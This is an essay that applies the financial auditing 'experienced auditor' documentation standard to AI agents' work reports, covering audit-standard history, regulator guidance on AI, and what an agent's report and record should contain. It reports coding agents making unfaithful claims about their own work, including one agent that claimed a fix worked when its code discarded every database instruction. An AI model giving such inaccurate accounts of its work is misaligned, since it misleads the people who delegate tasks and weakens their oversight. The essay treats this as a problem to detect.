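# Applying the audit documentation standard to AI agent reports

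## What the experienced-auditor test requires

The experienced-auditor test is a financial auditing rule that requires an auditor's records to let a competent auditor who took no part in the audit understand the work done, its results and the conclusions reached. The rule covers audits of company accounts and does not bind people who ask an AI agent to repair a program or research a market. But someone reading an agent's report on work they delegated is in roughly the same position as an audit inspector, and auditors and their regulators have argued for more than twenty years about what an inspector needs in writing.

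### Audits, agents and the records each leaves

A company's managers prepare its financial statements. In an audit, accountants from an outside firm check those statements and give an opinion on whether they present the company's finances fairly in all material respects, meaning without errors or frauds large enough to matter to the people who rely on them. Auditors cannot check every transaction, so they test a selection and aim for reasonable assurance. The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), describes this as a high but not absolute level of assurance in *General Responsibilities of the Auditor in Conducting an Audit* (2024). The PCAOB is a nonprofit corporation that Congress created to oversee the audits of public companies.

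Investors see only the opinion, not the working papers that support it. Working papers, also called audit documentation, are the auditors' written record of the procedures they performed, the evidence they obtained and the conclusions they reached. A procedure is a single check, such as writing to a customer to ask how much it owes. Working papers can be on paper or electronic, and include memoranda, letters, schedules of figures and plans of the work. Auditors keep the papers for each engagement, or audit job, in one file.

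An AI agent is a system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps, without a person instructing it at each one. It may run commands, edit documents or search the web for hours. While it works, the software around it writes a trace, a log of every message, tool call and tool result. When it stops, it delivers a work report, its account of what it did and found. Each checkable statement in the report is a claim.

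Reliance on such reports is clearest in programming. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes developers who hand off a task and return to a report instead of following each action, and agents that resume a job in a new session with only the earlier records to rely on. In one case, a user complained that a program could not find its database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that they would now exist before anything tried to query them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. A second look at the new code, taken only after the user objected, showed that it discarded every database instruction it received because each one began with a comment.

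That report contained an unfaithful claim, meaning one about the agent's own work that its records contradict or do not support. Yang and colleagues found at least one such claim in 162 (37.24%) of the 435 work reports they sampled. One researcher compared each report with the preceding conversation and tool records, and another verified the judgments. The sample comes from a single collection of developers' conversations with coding agents, so the rate may be quite different for agents that do legal research or bookkeeping.

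The agent corresponds to the auditor, not the audited company, because it carries out the procedures and writes the account of them. The person who delegated the task is like a PCAOB inspector, who generally gets access to the papers only after the audit firm has closed its file. Neither watched the work being done. The inspector has some advantages, since audit firms answer to the PCAOB and inspectors are trained auditors. The person who delegated the task has an advantage that inspectors lack, because the agent's trace automatically records each step as it happens. But a trace can run to thousands of entries, and a developer who delegates a task is unlikely to want to read them all.

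For agent work, the counterpart of the experienced auditor is an experienced reviewer, someone who is competent in the field of the task but took no part in the work.

### The wording, element by element

Paragraph .06A of *AS 1215*, the PCAOB's standard on audit documentation, sets out the American version of the test. Working papers must contain enough information for an experienced auditor who has "no previous connection with the engagement" to understand four things about the procedures: their nature, timing, extent and results. The same reader must be able to understand the evidence that the team obtained and the conclusions it reached. That auditor must also be able to determine who did the work and when they completed it, and who reviewed it and when.

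Suppose an auditor writes to forty of a company's customers and asks each what it owed on 31 December. The nature of the procedure is written confirmation from an outside party, which is more reliable than a manager's word. Its timing covers both the day the auditor sent the letters and the date the answers concern. Its extent is forty customers out of the company's total. The results might be thirty-five replies, two of which dispute the balance. The reply letters are the evidence. The conclusion might be that the company's figure for customer debts is acceptable once the company corrects two accounts.

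If an agent moves a company's billing program to a new database and reports that all the tests pass, an experienced reviewer can follow the sentence and still understand very little about the work. The reviewer can't tell whether the tests were the company's own or written by the agent for this job, or whether there were four hundred or twelve. When the tests ran matters most, because a test that ran before the agent's last edit is no evidence about the program it delivered. Yang and colleagues treat this timing problem as peculiar to work reports, which describe past events and past states, such as which version of a program a test checked, as well as the finished product.

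The names and dates in audit documentation let an inspector see whether a trainee did the hardest part of the work and whether anyone senior reviewed it before the firm signed its opinion.

Most of the world outside the United States uses International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 230, which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board issues and national bodies adopt. The UK version, the Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 230* (2025), adds some requirements. The Hong Kong Institute of Certified Public Accountants publishes *Hong Kong Standard on Auditing 230* (2009) and states that, as of March 2025, it conforms with the international text. Paragraph 8 is the same in the UK and Hong Kong versions apart from the names of the standards. Like the US standards, it requires documentation that an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the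 audit could understand, and it lists much the same things for that auditor to understand, but the US and international standards differ in several places.

| Element | AS 1215 (United States) | ISA 230 (international) |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures | Nature, timing, extent and results | The same, for procedures that serve to comply with the standards and the law |
| Evidence | Evidence obtained | Evidence obtained |
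| Conclusions | Conclusions reached | Conclusions on significant matters, with the significant professional judgments behind them |
| Who did the work, and when | Part of the test | A separate duty, in paragraph 9 |
| Review | Who and when, as part of the test | Who, when and how far the review went, in paragraph 9 |
| The reader | Has a reasonable understanding of audit activities and has studied the company's industry and its accounting and auditing issues | Has practical audit experience and a reasonable understanding of audit processes, the standards and the law, the business environment and the industry's issues |
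| Spoken explanations | Not enough alone (paragraph .09) | Not enough alone (explanatory note A5) |

Some of these differences matter little in practice. An auditor who follows paragraph 9 of ISA 230 will have recorded the names and dates that the American test requires. The difference over judgment matters more. Under AS 1215, the reader must be able to understand the conclusions, and judgment appears elsewhere, among the factors that determine how much to document. Under ISA 230, the reader must also be able to understand the significant judgments that led to the conclusions. That wording is a better model for agent work, since an agent makes many choices that nobody instructed it to make. The ISA 230 rule on review is also more useful because it requires a record of the review's extent. The name of a person who looked over an agent's output conveys little unless the record also shows how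 much of it they read.

Working alone does not exempt an auditor from paragraph 8 of ISA 230. When one partner does all the work on a small audit, the papers can be thinner, since there is no team to instruct or supervise. Under explanatory note A16, the partner must still comply with paragraph 8 because outsiders may review the file for regulatory or other purposes. A developer who works alone with one agent is in a similar position, because somebody else may need the record next year even if nobody does today.

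### Whether the December 2026 amendment changes the test

An amended AS 1215 takes effect on 15 December 2026, but the test stays the same. According to the PCAOB's notice at the head of the current text, the amendments affect only paragraphs .09 and .11, and a comparison with the amended *AS 1215* confirms this. In .09, the board updated the title of another standard it cites. In .11, it slightly rearranged a list of matters, such as staff training, that a firm may document centrally. The wording of paragraph .06A is unchanged.

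The two edits came out of a larger project, QC 1000, the board's new standard on how audit firms run their own quality control. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which must approve the board's rules, published notice that the board was postponing the whole package by one year from December 2025, with no proposed change to the text. In September 2026 the PCAOB (2026) amended QC 1000 but kept the postponed date. The SEC gave the amendments final approval on 2 November (Bramwell, 2026).

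The last revision to the test was a small one, in the 2024 release on general responsibilities. The board moved the test from the end of paragraph .06 into its own paragraph, .06A, and changed "the person who reviewed the work" to "the person or persons". It also added to .06 a requirement that the papers show who did the work, who reviewed it and the date of the review. One commenter objected that .06A already covered this and proposed cutting the repeated words from .06. The board kept them because, in its view, .06 concerns showing that particular people did and reviewed the work, while .06A concerns how much information is enough for the experienced auditor.

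### Where the wording came from

The requirement that the experienced auditor have no previous connection to the audit comes from government auditing. The US General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress and now the Government Accountability Office, set a documentation rule for audits of public bodies. Audit papers had to let an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit ascertain the evidence that supported the auditors' significant judgments and conclusions. In the background to the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 3*, the 2004 standard that later became AS 1215, the board explained that government auditors had needed this rule because GAO auditors had long reviewed audits in which they had not taken part.

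Company auditors had no standing outside reviewer of that kind until Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The Act created the PCAOB and gave it the power to inspect audit firms. Section 103 directed the board to write standards requiring firms to keep audit documentation for at least seven years, "in sufficient detail to support the conclusions reached". Congress did not specify who would judge whether the detail was sufficient. Because the board's inspectors would review company audits as GAO auditors reviewed government ones, the board adopted the reader the GAO used, an experienced auditor. It also had the advice of the earlier Panel on Audit Effectiveness, which had wanted documentation rules specific enough for a firm's internal inspectors and outside reviewers to assess the quality of an audit.

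The board held a public roundtable on 29 September 2003 with companies, audit firms, investors and regulators. It decided that the profession's existing standard, Statement on Auditing Standards No. 96, was not enough to meet the board's duty under the Act. The PCAOB's *Board Proposes Two Auditing Standards, Amendment to Interim Auditing Standards* (2003) announced a unanimous vote on 12 November to propose a replacement. The board received 38 comment letters and adopted the standard on 9 June 2004. The wording it then sent for approval, published in the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule on Auditing Standard No. 3* (2004), already has every element of today's test.

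The board changed the GAO's sentence when borrowing it. The GAO's version requires that the reader be able to find the evidence that supports the important conclusions. The board's November 2003 draft required that the reader be able to understand the work, who did it and when, who reviewed it and when, and the conclusions. The final text added the nature, timing, extent and results of the procedures, and the evidence. The resulting record is much fuller, but .06A requires only that the reader understand the evidence and the conclusions, not that the evidence support the conclusions. The board covers that support in neighbouring paragraphs, so anyone who borrows .06A alone for agent reports will lose the requirement.

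Some commenters also wanted the board to say more about who the experienced auditor was. Several thought that only a veteran engagement partner, the senior auditor who runs an audit, could understand everything in a file. The board instead defined the experienced auditor as someone who has a reasonable understanding of audit activities and has studied the company's industry and its accounting and auditing issues, so papers that only a veteran partner can follow fail the test.

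### The presumption that the board dropped

The hardest argument of 2003 and 2004 was over work that auditors said they had done but had not documented. California had just settled the question by statute. According to *Be aware*, a notice to accountants about the state's new laws, from 1 January 2003 they had to keep papers that would let a knowledgeable reviewer with no previous experience of the engagement understand the audit. If those papers were missing and a dispute arose, the work was presumed not to have been done unless the accountant could prove otherwise, which is called a rebuttable presumption. Charles Drott of the California Board of Accountancy took part in the PCAOB's roundtable, according to the PCAOB's transcript (2003), and the PCAOB's proposal adapted the California provision.

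Commenters raised two main objections to the PCAOB's proposed presumption that undocumented work was not done. Some feared that courts might treat a presumption in a professional standard as a rule of evidence, in lawsuits and proceedings far outside the PCAOB's control. Critics also said that the presumption would be impossible to rebut in practice, because the proposal did not accept an auditor's oral explanation alone as proof of undocumented work. They argued that a standard-setter should not tell a court how much weight to give a witness's testimony.

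Other commenters thought the whole approach was unworkable. They read the draft as requiring auditors to write up every conversation with managers and every passing conclusion, and predicted that files would get bulkier but no better. The board made some concessions. It said auditors should document an inquiry to management when it is important to a particular procedure, but need not document every conversation. They need not record each interim conclusion, since early views often rest on incomplete information. They should record a final conclusion for every procedure unless it is readily apparent from the results.

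In response to the legal objection, the board dropped the phrase "rebuttable presumption" but kept most of the substance in paragraph 9, now .09. The paragraph applies when, after the deadline for assembling the file, the auditor learns from a gap in the papers or otherwise that someone may not have performed a procedure, obtained the evidence or reached an appropriate conclusion. That deadline used to be 45 days after the auditor released the report and is now 14. The auditor must determine whether the work was sufficient and, if it was, demonstrate this with "persuasive other evidence". An oral explanation alone does not count, though it may clarify other written evidence. If the demonstration succeeds, the auditor considers what to add to the file. If it fails, the auditor moves to a separate standard for problems discovered after the report is released.

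The board also changed the requirement that auditors document their procedures, evidence and conclusions, replacing "should" in the proposal with "must" in the final standard. In the board's vocabulary, "must" makes the duty unconditional, so failing to document is a violation even if the auditor did the work perfectly.

For an auditor facing an inspector, the presumption and paragraph .09 differ only slightly. Under both, if the file has a gap, the auditor must prove the work was done, and an oral explanation is not enough. The board's change separated more clearly the question of whether the auditor did the work from the question of whether the auditor recorded it. A missing document breaches the duty to record and is a reason to doubt that the work was done, but it does not settle whether the auditor did the work.

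The PCAOB distrusted oral accounts for practical reasons. In 2004 it described them as time-consuming and sometimes inaccurate, and noted that staff who know an engagement may have moved on by the next one. In 2024, when it shortened the deadline for closing the file, it added that people find it hard to recall and describe procedures long after performing them. ISA 230 similarly says that documentation written after the work is likely to be less accurate than documentation written at the time.

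Both parts of this approach also apply to agents. Yang and colleagues drew a distinction similar to the board's in their rules for labelling claims. They called a claim unfaithful only if there was evidence against it or it asserted more than the records established, so the agent's failure to test a claim was not enough. Where the evidence was unavailable, they left the claim unresolved. They note that a gap in the support does not by itself show that a claim is false.

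When someone asks an agent afterwards whether it really ran the tests, its answer is the counterpart of an oral explanation. The answer is new text from the same kind of system that wrote the report, sometimes produced in a new session that has only a summary of the earlier work. The board allows oral explanations to clarify written evidence, and an agent's answer can do this by pointing to the command and its output in the trace. A reply of "yes, all tests passed" only repeats the agent's claim.

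### What a file can pass without

The American and international texts both use the verb "understand", which sets a modest requirement. An auditor might examine three invoices out of nine thousand, find no errors and conclude that the company's sales figure is right. If the papers record this plainly, with names and dates, an experienced auditor can understand what the first auditor did and see that it was nowhere near enough. The papers meet .06A, but the audit is bad and breaches other rules, including the requirement in paragraph .15 that the auditor obtain sufficient evidence before releasing the report. An inspector can catch the bad audit because the papers are clear.

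Papers also fail the test if nobody else can follow them, even when the auditor reached the right answer by sound methods. Yang and colleagues make the same distinction for agents, which can report an unfinished task accurately or a successful one inaccurately. A reader who learns that a work report would satisfy an experienced reviewer therefore still knows little about the work itself.

The test requires that the reader be able to understand the work, but not to repeat it. Auditors use the term re-performance for independently repeating a procedure to check its result, and some procedures do not allow this. An auditor who watched a warehouse stock count on 31 December cannot watch it again in March, and an agent that read a live price from a website may find a different price an hour later. Someone who was not involved can still understand what each of them did. Where repetition is possible,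 papers that make the work understandable will often help with it, but they may leave out details that a second person would need, such as a program's exact settings.

The test also assumes that the record is true, and this assumption matters more for agents than for auditors. A clear account of a procedure would let a stranger understand it even if nobody had performed it. The board addresses this problem through paragraph .06, which requires the papers to demonstrate that the auditor did the work, and through inspection and penalties. For an agent, the best protection is probably the trace, because the surrounding software writes it rather than the agent. A reviewer who has only the work report has to trust that the agent performed the procedures it describes.

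The test is more useful when the record is honest but lacks detail. In the database case, it requires the report to state how the agent checked that the tables would exist, when it did so, and what the result was. Such a report would either have described a restart of the server and what happened next, or have shown that the agent never tried one. An experienced reviewer could have noticed a missing restart without knowing that the new code discarded its instructions.

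## Deciding who the report is for and how much to record

How much a record must explain depends on what its reader already knows. An auditor therefore needs a particular kind of reader in mind before deciding how much to write, and so does anyone who wants a usable report from an agent. The person delegating the work can specify the reader and the level of detail in the agent's instructions before the work starts.

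### What the reader already knows

The PCAOB expects the experienced auditor to understand auditing and to have studied the company's industry. ISA 230 also requires practical audit experience and some knowledge of the law and the business environment. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 230* (2023), the Irish regulator's edition of ISA 230, allows the experienced auditor to come from inside or outside the firm.

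ISA 230 requires an experienced auditor to have practical audit experience, whereas AS 1215, read literally, would accept someone who had studied auditing closely but never worked on an audit. The ISA 230 requirement is worth keeping for agent work. Someone who has repaired programs knows that a test can pass because it never reached the changed code, and will look for that in a report.

Neither definition requires the reader to know anything about the company itself. When the company is a shop, the reader understands retailing in general, so the auditor can leave out how shops generally value their stock but must record how this one does it.

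In 2004, some commenters asked the PCAOB to assume a more senior reader. This would in effect have let auditors record less, because an auditor need not write down what the reader already knows. One commenter wanted the reader to have the experience and knowledge that the audit itself required, including knowledge of current issues in the company's industry. Another wanted the reader to match the auditor with final responsibility for the engagement. The PCAOB required the industry knowledge but not the seniority. A partner with twenty years' experience can often guess a missing step from habit, but the file is still incomplete.

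Suppose an online shop has an agent change how its checkout rounds sales tax. The experienced reviewer of that change has written and reviewed programs before. They know how programmers test and track changes, which is the counterpart of audit processes, and have a reasonable grasp of coding conventions and the tax rules that shops must follow. They also know how online checkouts work and what tends to go wrong in them, such as the tiny errors that arise when a computer stores decimal fractions in binary. The report doesn't need to explain any of this. It has to state what the shop asked for, which tax rule the agent applied, what this program's own names and settings mean, and why the agent rounded each item instead of the total. If an older program handles refunds and the agent didn't change it, the report must mention that too, because the reader couldn't know it from general experience.

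Suppose an education charity asks an agent whether free school breakfasts improve attendance. The experienced reviewer of the resulting literature review has assessed studies before and knows how research databases work, how reviews are usually reported and how schools count attendance. They also know the standard difficulty in this field, that schools that volunteer for a breakfast programme may differ from those that don't. The file must include the charity's original question, including the ages and countries it cared about, and the agent's searches. It must also show which studies the agent read in full and which it knew only from a summary, and explain why the agent left out any study that a specialist would expect to find.

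The experienced reviewer has "no previous connection" with the work, so the report can't rely on a private vocabulary. In a long job, a person and an agent build one up without noticing, with phrases such as "option B" or "the second fix". Both of them understand "implemented option B as agreed", but nobody else does. The person who delegated the work can't stand in for the experienced reviewer, however competent they are, because they wrote the instructions and remember the discussion, and so will understand a report that a stranger could not follow.

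Readers may also lack the reviewer's competence. The charity's director might not know how to weigh one study against another, and the test does not require the file to explain how. Auditors deal with this by producing separate documents, an opinion that investors read and working papers that inspectors read. An agent can do the same by putting a short answer in plain words above a file written for the experienced reviewer.

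Knowing the background often helps the person who checks the work. The UK audit regulator's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (Financial Reporting Council, 2026) advises that whoever reviews an AI tool's output should be competent to spot its deficiencies, which for some uses means a specialist. It adds that knowledge of the engagement may improve the review. In one of its worked examples, a tool summarises a company's board minutes, and the guidance suggests that a team member who understands the company should review the summary. Similarly, the shop's lead developer is probably the best person to check the tax change, but the agent should still write its report for someone who doesn't know the project. The developer may leave, and AS 1215 lists auditors new to the engagement and a successor firm among a file's possible readers.

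### Whether the reader can be an AI model

ISA 230 defines the experienced auditor as "an individual" with practical experience, which plainly means a person. That wording does not bind people who delegate work to agents, so they could use a model as the reader if it can do the reader's job.

The FRC guidance lists having one language model review another's work as a way to reduce errors in an AI system. Models differ in their capabilities and biases, so a second model may find problems that the first one missed. The FRC considers that even the same model can give a meaningful review if the prompt sets different priorities and objectives from those it had when it produced the work. The review can lead to a new draft, a decision to accept or reject the output, or a referral to a person.

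The regulator does not expect such reviews to replace people. It holds that language models' inherent limitations will always leave some risk of deficient output, and presents human review and oversight as a way to reduce it. According to the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet*, the audit firm and the engagement partner keep full responsibility for audit quality. Germer (2026) takes a harder line in *The $290,000 proof that AI cannot audit itself*, citing large firms' recent failures to control hallucinations, which are statements a model has made up.

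Those failures are a good reason not to let a model decide whether work is right. But the reader in the experienced-auditor test only has to judge whether the file makes the work understandable. If a model cannot find when the tests ran, and the file really doesn't record it, the model has found a gap, whatever its other faults. A model's judgment that everything is clear is weaker evidence. Models have broad knowledge and readily fill gaps with plausible guesses, so a person may still not understand a file that a model finds clear.

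Under ISA 230, the reader must have "no previous connection" with the engagement but may belong to the same firm. By that reasoning, the same model could qualify in a new session, much as a colleague from another audit team could. But the model should not see the earlier conversation, a summary of it or any notes the agent carries between sessions. It should receive only the file, because a reader that can search the whole project may find a missing fact there and never notice that the file lacked it.

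The comparison with a colleague is imperfect because two sessions of one model have exactly the same training, while two auditors at one firm have different training and careers. A phrase that seemed clear to the model when it wrote the report will probably also seem clear when it reads the report. A model from another developer is therefore a better reader, and for work that matters, a person is better still.

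### How much the file has to hold

Paragraph .07 of AS 1215 lists five factors that determine the nature and extent of documentation. The PCAOB added it to the final standard in 2004 and meant it for reviewers as well as auditors, so that the person judging a file uses the same list as the person who wrote it. The table applies the factors to two jobs the online shop might give an agent. The sales tax change rates high on every factor, and correcting the spelling on the help pages rates low.

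| Factor in paragraph .07 | Changing how the checkout rounds sales tax | Correcting spelling on the help pages |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the procedure | The agent runs tests and recalculates past invoices, and the finished code shows neither | A comparison of the old and new text shows the whole job |
| Risk of a material misstatement (for an agent, an error that matters) | Every customer could pay the wrong amount for months | A missed error costs almost nothing |
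| Judgment required | The agent chooses how to read an ambiguous tax rule | Hardly any |
| Significance of the evidence | The match with past invoices carries most of the conclusion | No single check carries much weight |
| Conclusions that are not obvious from the work | Passing tests do not show that the totals obey the tax rule unless someone explains how the tests cover it | The corrected text speaks for itself |

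For the spelling job, two sentences would be enough to name the pages the agent changed and confirm that it changed nothing else. The tax change might need a page or more, mostly on how the agent interpreted the rule and on the comparison with past invoices.

The factors apply to each assertion in the accounts, meaning each claim the company in effect makes, such as that its customers really owe the sums it lists. An audit file can therefore cover some assertions in more detail than others. An agent's report can do the same with its claims. It needs to fully support the claim that the new totals obey the tax rule, but can mention in a line at most that the agent also tidied a comment in the code.

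IAASA's text has a similar list with some additions. The most useful addition for agents is the nature and extent of the exceptions found, meaning items that did not come out as expected. If the agent discovers that one of the "misspellings" on the help pages was a product name that the shop's search function relies on, the job is no longer minor and the report should record more.

The person who delegates the job should set the rating, or at least see it, because an agent that rates its own task as minor also limits how much of its work others can check.

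### What can stay out

In 2004, critics complained that the draft standard would make files bulkier but no better. Part of their objection was that it imposed an unqualified duty to document and, in their view, left no room for the auditor's judgment. Commenters also noticed that the draft omitted a sentence from the government auditing standards that left the quantity, type and content of documentation to the auditor's professional judgment. The profession's old standard had repeated that sentence almost word for word.

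The PCAOB declined to restore the sentence. It replied that auditors use judgment in nearly every part of their work, including documentation, and that nothing in the standard prevented this, so there was no need to say so each time. It added that one aim was for auditors to properly consider the need to document in light of the time and cost of the job. The omission probably made thin files harder to defend, since an auditor could have cited the sentence as permission.

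The board also conceded that auditors don't have to record routine conversations or interim conclusions. IAASA's notes add superseded drafts, notes of preliminary thinking, copies later corrected for typing errors, and duplicates. According to the notes, it is neither necessary nor practicable for auditors to document every matter they considered or every judgment they made. The FRC's guidance on documenting AI tools, *AI in audit* (2025), similarly lets auditors who run a tool several times use their judgment about whether to document the key aspects of every run or only the final one.

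Most of this applies easily to agents. An agent looking for the cause of a fault may first suspect the database, then discover that the cause was an out-of-date copy of a page. The report can leave out the database theory unless the agent changed something in the database while it held that theory and didn't undo the change.

The objection about volume applies differently to agents, though. In 2004, a long file was mainly a burden on the auditors who had to write it. An agent can write forty pages in minutes, and the trace automatically records every message and interim step, so the burden of length falls almost entirely on the reader. It is therefore more important to leave things out, because an agent told simply to "document everything" can bury the one judgment that mattered under pages of routine steps.

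### Whether AI work needs a fuller record than human work

Auditors already face this question because they use AI tools in their own audits. CalCPA, the California accountants' society, holds that the American standard for audits outside the PCAOB's remit applies in full to procedures that use AI. A note that "AI tool was used" does not satisfy it. As with any other procedure, the documentation must let an experienced auditor understand the nature of the AI procedures, the basis for the conclusions and the significant judgments made in evaluating the output. People disagree about whether meeting this standard takes more writing when AI did the work.

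Those who favour more documentation point to how hard a model's reasoning is to inspect. According to the FRC, the "black box" nature of many AI models, and their ability to learn autonomously, make it more important to document clearly how a firm developed and governs a tool and how it made the tool explainable. Chiarelli, in *AI Wrote It. You Signed It. Now What?*, writes that clients of professional services generally expect to be able to verify the work, but the reasoning behind AI-assisted work is often unavailable or difficult to interpret. Bacudo (2026), in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*, reports that the American Institute of CPAs has warned that AI can distort evidence and audit judgments unless firms strengthen their controls, supervision and scepticism. That warning mainly supports closer supervision, and it supports longer files only so far as supervisors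 need them.

The FRC also gives reasons to record less. If a team uses a language model to research a company's environment and then checks every output against the cited source, the regulator accepts that the team may document less about the tool, because the checking makes the use of AI less relevant. The audit file may not need to mention tools that only draft papers or answer questions about the firm's methods, if an experienced auditor could understand the basis for the audit report without that information. The regulator also warns that documenting too much can take time from work that would do more for audit quality. Rapps (2026), in *How skepticism toward AI may improve audit quality*, sees a double standard in how the profession treats AI, but suggests that it may eventually make the whole audit process more transparent, including the human work.

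The two worked examples in the FRC's 2026 guidance suggest that how much to record depends more on the amount of later checking than on whether a machine did the work. In one, an AI tool summarises board minutes, and the auditor must read the minutes as well as the summary. The audit file records that the team used the tool to focus its reading, how the output informed any further work, and what the team concluded. In the other, a tool scores a company's contracts for the risk that their revenue has been misreported, and nobody reviews the scores contract by contract. The file for this example also records the team's assessment of whether the tool was suitable, the contracts the team selected, the risk indicators each one showed, and the tests the auditors then performed. In both cases the firm keeps its other records about the tool centrally.

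There is still some reason to keep fuller records, because readers make assumptions about people that may not hold for agents. Someone reading a colleague's literature review assumes the colleague opened the papers it lists. Yang and colleagues found an unfaithful claim in more than a third of the coding reports they sampled, which is a reason not to extend that trust to an agent. Their study gives no matching rate for human programmers, though, so it cannot show that agents are worse. For the charity's review, the agent should record which papers it opened, even though a human researcher might reasonably omit this. If someone at the charity has since checked every finding against its source paper, a note of that check could replace most of the detail.

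## Recording who did the work and what was done

Once the person delegating a job has chosen a reader and a level of detail, the agent needs to know which facts to record. The audit standards list most of them. Paragraph 9 of ISA 230 requires the auditor to record who did the work and who reviewed it, the dates of both, and the identifying characteristics of the items tested. Paragraphs .06, .06A and .10 of AS 1215 contain similar requirements. These rules are written for people who mostly examine documents, so they need some adapting to fit an agent.

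### Identifying the agent

An inspector can use an auditor's initials on a working paper to find out more about that auditor. Under paragraph .11 of AS 1215, a firm may keep its records of staff competence and training in one central place, so an inspector can look up whether "J.M." was a trainee. An inspector can learn much less from the name of an agent product, because the same product may run on one model in March and another in April, and two people who use it on the same day may have given it different tools and standing instructions.

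The FRC's June 2025 guidance gives a regulator's view of what should replace the initials. When a team uses AI for an audit procedure, the FRC suggests that the audit file include a short description of the tool and its purpose, the version numbers of the tool and the model, any changes the team made to the configuration, and the data or prompts it entered. It also suggests that the team explain why the tool suited the job, how it made sure the data were complete and accurate, and how it used the output. The FRC calls the guidance non-prescriptive and assesses firms only against the auditing and quality management standards.

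That list works for agents almost unchanged. It needs a few more fields because an agent chooses its own steps, can act on other systems and may pass work to other agents. The table shows these fields filled in for the online shop's change to how its checkout rounds sales tax.

| Field | What to record | The sales tax change |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The exact version of the model and of the agent software, with start and finish times | Both version numbers; 09:10 to 11:52 on 17 November |
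| Configuration | Reasoning setting, limits on time or steps, any modification | High reasoning setting; a four-hour limit, which the job did not reach |
| Instructions | The original request, standing instructions and later changes | The shop's request, its coding rules, and one later message excluding gift cards |
| Data | Source, date and size of what the person supplied | An export of 18,240 invoices from January to October |
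| Tools and permissions | What the agent could use, and what it could change | It could edit the checkout code, and could read the invoices but not alter them |
| Sub-agents | Each one's task, model and permissions | One, which compared the new totals with past invoices |
| Human approvals | What the agent proposed, who decided, and when | Priya Shah approved rounding each item at 10:25 |
| Reviewer | A named person, the date and how much they read | Tom Reid read the new tax code and the invoice comparison on 18 November, but not the tests |

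The model version should come from the software's settings, because a model may misreport its own version. The settings may contain only a general name that always refers to the supplier's newest model, and that name will not identify the model used six months earlier. For tools that a supplier updates continuously without version numbers, the FRC expects the firm to document how it ensures the tool remains appropriate. Recording an agent's exact start and finish times also helps, since the supplier may be able to work out from them which model was running.

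The FRC also lets a team leave out the version number if the firm's software blocks every version except the latest approved one. That works for a firm with a dated list of approved versions, but the shop has no such list and should record the number. Some audit firms may also struggle to identify the version. In *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), an article from ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, technology board chair Daniel Clark points out that most AI tools now used in audits are features added to existing products. He wanted more advice on what to ask the suppliers. Ian Pay, ICAEW's head of data analytics, adds that smaller firms rely heavily on outside providers because they have no in-house technology specialists.

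According to a CalCPA article, PCAOB inspectors have faulted firms that used AI to pick out unusual accounting entries without documenting how they calibrated the algorithm, what data it used or how they evaluated false alarms. The article does not name the firms or the inspection reports. It treats the missing documentation as a deficiency whether or not the tool's output was correct, which fits the PCAOB's separation of doing the work from recording it. It also reports one board member's worry that inspectors might go too far and expect firms to "turn over every rock" in documenting AI models. That could make AI-assisted procedures harder to defend than manual sampling. The fields in the table should avoid most of this burden because they describe choices people made about the agent, not the model's internal workings.

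The file needs to contain the instructions in their original words. In a long job, an agent may compress earlier messages to fit its context window, the limited amount of text a model can consider at once. The FRC's guidance of March 2026 warns that repeated compression can alter the meaning of the original prompt until the system drifts from its goal. If the file contains only the agent's final restatement of the task, a reviewer can't detect the drift, because the work will match the restatement.

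A reviewer can learn from the agent's permissions what it could have done, which a list of its actions doesn't show. If the agent could only read the invoice database, the reviewer can rule out accidental changes to the data without checking each command. If it could have issued refunds to customers, the reviewer will want to check that it didn't.

### Approvals and the named reviewer

People oversee an agentic tool at what the FRC's March 2026 guidance calls control points. The firm decides when these occur, for example when the tool has an intermediate result ready, is about to take a certain action or has run for a set time. The person may then authorise the action, stop the tool or choose what it does next. The FRC warns that the output may suffer if that person does not understand the task's purpose, lacks technical knowledge or shows automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's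 output too readily.

An entry that reads only "approved" doesn't show what the person agreed to. Suppose the shop's agent asks "Round each item separately?" and Priya Shah clicks yes. If the question did not mention that refunds would still round the total, Shah never agreed to the mismatch. The file should include the question as the person saw it, along with the answer, the name and the time. It should also distinguish a considered decision from a standing permission. Someone who tells an agent at nine o'clock to go ahead with every edit has not approved the edit it makes at eleven, and marking forty such edits "approved" would exaggerate how much supervision took place.

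The contract-review example in the March guidance is a good test of what to file about such decisions. In the example, a tool scores contracts for the risk of misreported revenue. The tool first divides each contract into sections with stable identifiers. A language model then extracts terms that might indicate risk. Some terms, such as a refund clause, count because they are present. Others require an evaluation, such as whether control transfers to the customer over time, and the model makes each evaluation with a separate prompt. When the model is not confident about a term, it refers the question to a person. A calculator combines the results into a score, and the auditors test every contract above a threshold.

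The FRC's list of what the team files for this example includes the contracts selected and their risk indicators, but not the questions that the model referred to people, though the answers could change the sample. Suppose the model refers a question to an auditor about whether a "goodwill credit" counts as a refund, the auditor answers no, and thirty contracts fall below the threshold as a result. An experienced auditor could not understand the selection without knowing that answer, so it belongs in the file under the general test. The same applies to the answer whenever an agent stops to ask the person who delegated the job a question.

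The American Institute of CPAs addressed supervision in *AI Considerations for Financial Statement Auditors*, a practice aid it published in October 2026. One section covers companies' use of AI in financial reporting, and the other covers auditors' own tools. Umesh (2026) reports in *AICPA issues AI guidance for financial statement auditors* that the second section includes planning how a team will use AI on a particular engagement. The engagement partner should understand the tools, confirm that the firm has approved them and make sure that staff use them properly. Bacudo reports that the institute plans to add more questions and answers to this section, and quotes its chief auditor, Jennifer Burns, as saying that the auditor "remains responsible for the audit and the audit opinion".

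These are duties for people, and a person's name in the file is the simplest evidence that somebody took them on. Firms' public descriptions of their practice tend to be more general. Cohn (2026) reports in *PwC puts guardrails on AI in audit with human oversight* that PwC has been expanding its use of AI while keeping human oversight. That may be a sound policy, but someone reading a single file needs to know who oversaw the work and what they looked at.

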